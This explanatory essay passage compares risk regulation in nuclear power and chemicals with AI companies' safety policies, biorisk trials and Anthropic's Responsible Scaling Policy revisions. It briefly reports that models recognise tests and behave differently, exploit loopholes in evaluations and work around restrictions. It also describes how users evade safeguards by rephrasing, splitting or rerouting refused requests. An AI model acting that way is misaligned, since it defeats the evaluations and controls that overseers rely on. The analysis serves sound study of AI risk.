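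Nuclear regulators have much less experience to check their goals against. In 1986 the NRC decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal allowed a nuclear risk of 1 in 2 million a year. The accident rate came from records, but the 0.1 per cent was a judgement about how much risk a nuclear plant should be allowed to add.

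The NRC also uses a target of no more than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores. That is one core per 4,000 reactor-years, about 2.5 times the target rate. But the five reactors were of several older designs, and three of them melted after the same tsunami, so the record is weak evidence about the risk from a new reactor.

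### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Parliament put the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In a prosecution under the Act, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

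The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, added bands of risk, which it set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Band | Yearly chance of death for an individual | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk until further steps would be grossly disproportionate |
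| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Maintain the usual precautions |

Suppose each of 1,000 workers at a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed in a year, and a new barrier would halve that risk for 20 years. The barrier would prevent one death on average (1,000 × 0.00005 × 20). If preventing a death is worth £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to £2 million on it. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested that the cost of protecting workers could reach three times the benefit before it became grossly disproportionate. On that basis, the company should pay up to £6 million. For high risks to the public, HSE suggested a factor of ten.

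The British rule contains several value judgements. One is that workers may face ten times the risk of people living nearby, perhaps because workers are paid and have some choice. Others are the price of a life and how many times greater than the benefit a cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate. American operators under ALARA also had to decide what was reasonable, and the NRC complained that many had no clear point at which to stop. The British rule provides one, but courts have not turned "grossly disproportionate" into a fixed number.

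Companies often lack figures good enough for such a calculation. HSE's inspectors therefore mostly ask whether a company has followed established good practice, which lets them decide without measuring the risk. But good practice takes time to develop, so this approach helps them less with a new technology.

### Policy choices presented as science

The NRC openly called its choice of the linear model a policy decision. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that agencies often instead present policy choices as if science had dictated them. She built on Weinberg's idea of trans-science, which applies because an exact legal limit depends partly on assumptions about low doses that studies cannot test. In her account, some officials don't notice that they have gone beyond the science, some know and hide it, and others choose the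 limit first and look for scientific support afterwards.

Wagner blames the pressures officials face more than their characters. An official who says that science requires a certain limit is harder to attack than one who says that a few deaths are acceptable. Laws often require scientific grounds for a standard, and judges tend to defer to an agency's technical expertise but examine its policy reasoning more closely. Judges have sometimes asked for more precision than science could provide. In 1983 a federal appeals court overturned a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation, partly because the agency had based a precise estimate of cancer risk on a study of only 240 rats.

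Wilson and Anderson describe similar pressures in a dispute over ozone in the 1990s. An expert panel told EPA that no "bright line" separated the standards under discussion, so choosing between them was purely a policy decision. More than half the members then gave their personal opinions on where to set the standard. EPA's head, Carol Browner, told Congress that her proposal merely reflected the science, and her opponents quoted scientists who disagreed. The law did not let EPA consider costs when setting the standard, so people who thought the rule too expensive attacked the studies instead.

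A policy choice can also be hidden in an assessment without anyone intending it. Brown and Goble (1990), in *The Role of Scientists in Risk Assessment*, give the example of ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that farmers used on soil and stored grain. EPA's 1980 assessment covered food, air and contact with machinery but left out groundwater, an omission readers could have missed even if they had checked every calculation. Brown and Goble can only guess why EPA left it out, but they suspect missing data and the assessors' training played a part. They also suspect EPA had few options for replacing the pesticide in soil, its largest agricultural use. In 1983 officials found alarming amounts in groundwater in four states, and EPA suspended its use in soil.

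Wagner thought the charade kept the public out of decisions it should have had a part in, and led agencies to do years of research that could not settle those decisions. She proposed that agencies state where the science ended and their policy began, and that courts reward them for doing so.

Agencies have reasons to prefer technical language. If they apply the same scientific-looking rule to every chemical, companies get similar treatment, and officials cannot easily favour a friend. A rule with a technical justification may also survive a lawsuit that would overturn one openly based on a value judgement, which matters to an official who believes the rule will save lives.

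Consistency is a reason to have a fixed rule, but not to hide the values in it. The argument about lawsuits is harder to answer. Still, the Supreme Court's main opinion in a 1980 benzene case accepted that an agency could use cautious assumptions supported by reputable scientists, provided it first showed a significant risk. The NRC's openly stated policy has also remained the basis of its rules since 1991. Agencies can therefore sometimes be candid about their values and still defend their decisions, though a default that many scientists already accept may be easier to defend.

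### Values in the rule

In most of these cases, officials made their main value judgement once, when they wrote the rule. An engineer who calculates how often a hydraulic system fails does not have to decide how many crashes passengers should accept, because regulators decided that long ago. Two engineers with very different attitudes to risk may therefore reach the same decision. A researcher who compared only their decisions could conclude that values had no influence, even though both decisions would have changed if regulators had set a different goal. When evidence is missing, values can therefore have a large role in safety policy without each decision depending on who makes it.

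The British rule leaves more judgement to the individual case, since somebody has to decide when a cost is grossly disproportionate. Officials revisit the judgement behind even the firmer rules when they make an exception, as EPA proposes for formaldehyde, or revise the rule, as the NRC proposes for ALARA. Until then, a single judgement may cover people in different situations. The linear model has shaped protection for nurses who handle radioactive medicines and for families near a reactor, although the nurses accept the exposure as part of their job and the families may never have agreed to it.

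## Why is it hard to measure how dangerous an AI model is?

Aircraft engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure by measuring how often parts fail and multiplying the results. Estimating how dangerous an AI model is also requires multiplying, but people can measure few of the numbers they need. Biological risk is an example. The main fear is that a model might help someone make a weapon. According to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, every safety framework that leading AI companies had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

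A developer can start by testing the model's knowledge of biology. But the risk also depends on what the model can do with more effort or better tools, how much it would help a real attacker, how many attackers there are, and how well defences would stop them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon. The model's help adds 1 in 100,000 to a person's chance of success, but safeguards let only one in ten of them get that help. The model would then cause about 0.0002 extra attacks a year (200 × 0.00001 × 0.1), or one every 5,000 years. If all three numbers are five times too low, the true figure is one every 40 years, and if all three are five times too high, it is one every 625,000 years.

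### What a test score shows

A model's test score is the easiest thing to measure, because anyone with the questions and the model can repeat the test. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. But experts write such questions in technical language, and a novice using the model might not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

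Newer tests are closer to real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests built from the tidy charts in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of a real laboratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. Someone still has to guess how well a model's success on a computer would carry over to a physical laboratory.

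Until recently, companies could use low test scores to help rule out danger, because a model that knows little biology can't teach an attacker much. A high score removes this reassurance without showing that the risk is high, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either.

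A test can become less useful for identifying dangerous models as models improve. Suppose that every dangerous model passes a knowledge test, but only 5 in 100 harmless models do. If a model initially has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, Bayes' rule puts the chance after a pass at 69 per cent. If models in general then become more knowledgeable and 80 in 100 harmless ones pass, a pass raises the chance from 10 per cent to only 12. A fail would still show that a model is harmless, but most models would now pass. After a pass, Ana, Ben and Carl, the officials with thresholds of 5, 20 and 50 per cent, would disagree exactly as they did before the test.

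Harder questions keep benchmarks informative for a while. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks are no longer informative, though a set of difficult ones still separates stronger models from weaker ones. Recent models have improved mostly on these difficult tasks. In theory, these are the tasks that matter for real-world risk, but the scores can't confirm that judgement.

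### What a failed test leaves open

When a model fails a task, testers learn only that it failed with the tools, instructions and computing power they gave it. Someone else might get more out of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes large gains that developers have made by letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. A tester with little computing power could therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability it would show with more. Outside programmers may also need months to build useful tools on top of a new model, so early tests may miss what it can do with them.

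Ordinary users often don't draw on everything a model can do. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). But the novices with AI still did worse than the models alone. A patient attacker who practised might close some of that gap.

Testers can search harder for a dangerous ability by making more attempts, writing better instructions and switching off the model's safeguards. Each search that fails makes it less likely that the model has the ability, but testers can never be certain that it doesn't, because nobody can try every way of using a model.

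A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in evaluations during 2025, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Some models can also change their behaviour to suit the setting, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

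Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of models with a dangerous tendency and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers a 10 per cent chance of danger to about 1 per cent. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, the test catches only 45 per cent of them, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent. Testers could correct for this if they knew how often models recognised a test and acted on it. They can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model might also suspect one without writing it down.

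### Trials with novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by giving it to some participants and not to others. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and people who used the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. A similar experiment from 2023 had found no significant difference, so the newer models probably helped more. But a written plan doesn't show whether someone could do the necessary lab work, such as keeping cells alive.

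Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Eight people are too few to settle whether AI helps, though their success suggested that inexperience might be less of an obstacle than many experts had assumed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the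 models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

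Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the much lower rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore find no significant difference 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95 per cent of the time if AI made no difference, using the usual 5 per cent significance level. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling only from 50 to about 40 per cent after a non-significant result. For a tripling of the odds, the same calculation gives 22 per cent, so the trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

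Other results from the trial favoured the AI group. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

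A reader who wants to release models freely can quote the first pair of percentages from this experiment, and one who wants to restrict them can quote the 1.4, without either misreporting the results.

### Why the result has aged

The effect may be small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. If practical skill is the main obstacle, models that only give better written advice won't help people much.

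*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, people had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, and 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21 per cent. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was 41 per cent.

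Wrong advice from the models therefore seems to explain part of the result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether the people who chose wrongly would have managed the practical work, and better advice may only move the difficulty to the next step. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

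Trials will probably keep lagging behind the models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Developers released four new frontier models while it was under way, and the models that participants started with were at least eight months old when the results appeared. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, suggests running such trials about twice a year and using quick tests in between. This approach would work only for models whose developers can still tighten safeguards after release.

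The trial did settle a dispute about how well novices do without AI. Of the novices who had only the internet, 6.6 per cent completed the core tasks, which gives researchers a baseline if they repeat the trial with a similar group. But the trial does not show how much AI helps trained biologists, who might be more dangerous. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

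### Attackers and defences

A trial can't measure how many people would use a model in an attack. The best evidence comes from companies that monitor their own users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used its models for biological research that could support weapons development. One involved a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could help develop vaccines or weapons. The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

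Anthropic can count the cases of possible misuse it detects, but it has to guess how many it misses and what the people involved intend. Skilled attackers can make their requests look like ordinary science, and some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of people in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

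A developer can measure how often its filter stops a known kind of request, but that rate doesn't show how often attackers will still get help somewhere. For example, Anthropic's filter blocked the requests about the grant application, but the people behind them used a service that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the service's operator was back within days. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and that it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders attackers.

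How much danger a model adds also depends on what attackers could use instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the model Beam by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the report concludes that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability is "immaterial". Even if that is right, the comparison doesn't measure how dangerous the open-weight models are. The total risk could also grow large over a series of models, even if each adds little to the one before.

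### From a trial result to a probability

Anyone who wants an overall figure has to combine the measurements with all these guesses. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to do this. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the others were experts in biosecurity or virology. They estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

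The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the group said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. Most had expected AI to help novices more than it did in Active Site's trial. When 65 of them answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent.

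The forecasters also considered an imaginary trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would therefore only about double the estimated risk, presumably because forecasters thought novices would face many other obstacles to causing an outbreak. The forecasters' estimates differed from one another by much more than this increase.

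### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Evidence about cyberattacks is more direct because real attacks are common. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found individuals and small groups using Claude to run campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. In one case, AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) did nearly all the work of stealing access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Researchers can also run trials. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which 157 people attempted security challenges with or without AI.

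Loss of control is much harder to study than misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In a misuse trial, researchers can compare people who have a model with people who don't, and count how many in each group complete a task. For loss of control, they have no such comparison or agreed result to count. Instead they test abilities and tendencies that might contribute to it, such as working for long periods without help or evading supervision. Nobody has established how much of each would be dangerous. In early 2026, the report judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.

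Testers have some evidence, because they have caught models finding loopholes in evaluations. If an AI agent worked around a restriction while doing ordinary work, its developer would learn that such behaviour also happens outside tests. To estimate how often, the developer would need to know how many tasks agents had completed without trouble and how many lapses had gone unnoticed. Estimating the chance of a lasting loss of control would mean extrapolating from small failures to a much larger one. Aviation regulators can learn from minor faults because investigators have seen how such faults lead to crashes, but nobody has yet seen small AI failures lead to a lasting loss of control.

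## How have AI companies decided when their tests were inconclusive?

AI companies often have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and many have written policies that set out in advance what they will do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, eleven other companies had published such policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund).

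Anthropic built its policy around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. It grouped the safeguards into numbered levels. At Level 2, it trains models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protects the models' weights against opportunistic thieves. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Level 3 is meant to stop more sophisticated attackers, though not governments.

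### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards, which it had not used for any earlier model. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It had ruled out the need for them in its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it ruled out the need for stronger safeguards in Opus 4.

The policy required the stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. The burden of proof therefore fell on anyone who wanted weaker safeguards. Anthropic's testers had to show that Opus 4 could not help a terrorist, and they had not managed to. The company still presented its decision as voluntary, explaining that the policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. That account seems too favourable to the company,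 since the same policy required the higher standard when testers could not rule out the need for it.

This rule told Anthropic what to do about Opus 4, much as a default assumption tells a regulator what to do about a new chemical. But the company made several value judgements in writing and applying it:

1. It focused on weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, which puts rare catastrophes ahead of commoner harms such as fraud.
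2. It made doubt count against the model, which treats a missed danger as worse than a needless safeguard.
3. It chose which thieves to guard against. In the same month, Anthropic revised its policy so that Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.
4. It released the model while it was still investigating, instead of waiting for an answer.

Anthropic's caution had drawbacks. The company added classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones, but these needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which were meant to slow down anyone stealing the model's weights and make the theft easier to detect. To limit the drawbacks, it aimed the classifiers at long chains of instructions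 for making weapons rather than single facts anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve gas sarin. It could also remove the safeguards later if the model turned out not to need them.

A less burdensome precaution is justified at a lower probability of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous release would do 100 units of damage, and that safeguards with a burden of 1 unit would prevent it. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. If the only way to prevent the damage were a long pause with a burden of 25 units, the pause would be worthwhile only above 25 per cent. A company that put the chance at 10 per cent would add the safeguards but refuse to pause, with the same values in both cases. Anthropic's decision in 2025 therefore shows that it would accept a moderate burden for the sake of caution, but is little evidence of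 whether it would accept a heavy one.

The safeguards also protected people less well than Anthropic had believed. In August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3 of the policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that description.

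Two weeks earlier, the company had faced another inconclusive result. Its policy required an "affirmative case", explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, for any model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below this threshold, but admitted that ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In 2025, Anthropic had responded to doubt by applying stronger safeguards, but this time it treated the model as below the threshold. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Soon afterwards, version 3 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the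 2018–2024 rate into one.

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. Anthropic said its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to economic competition. One company might also be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down while its competitors did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

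These reasons are mostly factual claims, but none of them leads to a decision without a value judgement. The table pairs each claim with a judgement that the argument seems to depend on.

| Factual premise | Value premise |
|---|---|
| Tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. | Unclear evidence of danger does not justify a very costly pause. |
| Governments will not soon impose strict rules, and one company cannot meet the highest standards alone. | A company should promise only what it can realistically do, even if the remaining risk is too high. |
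| If Anthropic paused, less careful developers would lead and the total risk would rise. | A company should minimise the total risk, even if that means contributing to it. |

Someone could accept every fact in the table and still oppose the change, for example because they think no company may impose a serious risk on people who never agreed to it, whatever its competitors do. Someone else might share all of Anthropic's values but doubt the claim about competitors. That claim is the weakest of the factual premises, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had paused. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted the collective action it wanted. Anthropic also earns money by releasing models, which gives it a motive to believe that pausing would make the world less safe. The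 belief may still be true, but that motive is a reason to want evidence from somebody else.

Anthropic also defends the change on grounds of honesty. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because it would then have had to add expensive safeguards or even pause. In Douglas's terms, the wish to keep releasing models could have played a direct role in the finding. Version 3 reduces this incentive by making less depend on the finding. The drawback is that Anthropic can now report that the risk to the world is unacceptably high and release the model anyway.

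### If others will proceed anyway

Anthropic's claim about competitors relies on the idea of marginal risk. If a company holds back a dangerous model but others release equally dangerous ones anyway, it loses revenue and influence while making hardly anyone safer.

Companies can each truthfully say that their own model adds no risk, even when their models together create more risk than the public would accept. Suppose that five companies offer equally capable models without adequate safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year if at least one such model is available and zero if none is. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use another and the chance stays at 2 per cent, so each company's marginal risk is zero. Yet the five together create the whole 2 per cent, and could remove it by withdrawing all their models. If the public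 would accept no more than 1 per cent, the total is too high even though every company has passed a test of its own marginal risk.

Regulators in other fields have also used relative limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined its goal for reactor accidents relative to people's existing risk of accidental death. Most of that risk came from road accidents and falls, so nuclear companies could not raise the baseline by building less safe reactors. For an AI company, the baseline is largely what other AI companies have released, so each careless release makes the next one look more acceptable.

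The example shows that a limit on marginal risk cannot protect the public by itself, but the objection does not prove that any single company should stop. If the five companies cannot influence one another, one company withdrawing alone achieves nothing, so a company that cares only about consequences has no reason to withdraw.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, however, says that companies do influence one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices spread because employees and customers reward them. He writes that when candidates told rival companies they had chosen Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies almost always became more interested in it. If he is right, competitors' behaviour is not fixed, and a pause might do more good than the argument from marginal risk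 implies. Anthropic could reply that small practices spread more easily than a pause, which demands a much greater sacrifice. That is plausible, but it is another untested factual claim.

Anthropic's policy has always left some room for competitors' behaviour to affect its safeguards. The original version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before version 3, Anthropic began from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Under version 3, it begins from a lower level and will add the stronger safeguards if others adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

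The results could be very different, even though this may look like the same condition stated backwards. As with chemicals, what happens when nobody moves first depends on the default. If every company began with strong safeguards and weakened them only in response to a careless competitor, all of them could keep strong safeguards, whereas companies that all began with weak safeguards and waited for the others could all stay there.

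### A mixed assessment

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though their article gives only their own views. They first reacted to version 3 rather negatively, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, but they doubt that a report admitting to a high risk would do the same. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

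They became more positive about the new policy after studying it closely. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause. In their view, the company could have kept its commitment and paused when necessary, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to make a promise the company won't keep.

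In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals against which it grades its progress. It kept its Level 3 safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund welcome these changes but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

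Their case for preferring honesty is partly persuasive, but version 3 has not removed the incentive to call a marginal risk small, because Anthropic may still justify a release partly by arguing that it is. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must then approve the Risk Report. This adds a check, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

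*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3 among the company's failures to live up to its claims about safety. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and named decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model. Flexibility is useful when a threshold written years earlier turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it also lets a company accept more risk without having to say that its risk tolerance has changed.

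### Freedom to pause

Anthropic lists version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, as the newest on a page last updated on 2 December. In version 3.1, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. It also clarifies that "doubling the rate of progress", in the threshold for automated research, means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers might become twice as productive long before progress doubled, so the choice of meaning affects how soon a model reaches the threshold. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

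In November 2026 Anthropic chose to delay the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a delay to a model's release, with limits on employees' use of it in the meantime. Amodei said the decision was proactive and not a response to any incident, and that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

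A company without a commitment to pause can therefore still choose to slow down. Investors also saw less harm in the delay than Anthropic's argument about competitors would suggest, and pushed the company's shares up by about 7 per cent when the market opened. But six weeks is short, and investors might react less well to a delay that let a rival overtake the company.

Amodei still rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build AI safely would not meet that condition, so the burden of proof falls on the pessimists. In the case of Opus 4, by contrast, the company acted because it could not rule out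 a danger.

### Rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025, OpenAI made a choice much like the one about Opus 4 when it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required strong safeguards for any model with "High" capability in biology, meaning that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but as a precaution it treated the system as High.

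The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dealt with doubt by setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, so that a model should trigger the alert before it reached that level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks in 2025, Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. An unclear result led to full safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and to faster preparation at Google. This doesn't show that Google is generally less cautious, since its case concerned cyberattacks and the others concerned biology.

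Both companies also allowed for competitors being less careful. Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it publicly acknowledged the change, and that it remained more protective than the other developer. The condition about overall risk is another test of marginal risk, and any of the five companies in the earlier example would pass it. The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor is stricter, because it prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company by this route.

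The companies have also acted outside such rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after models misbehaved in a series of incidents. She adds that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. Without a reliable measurement, a threshold is of little help, and company leaders have to decide case by case.

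*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

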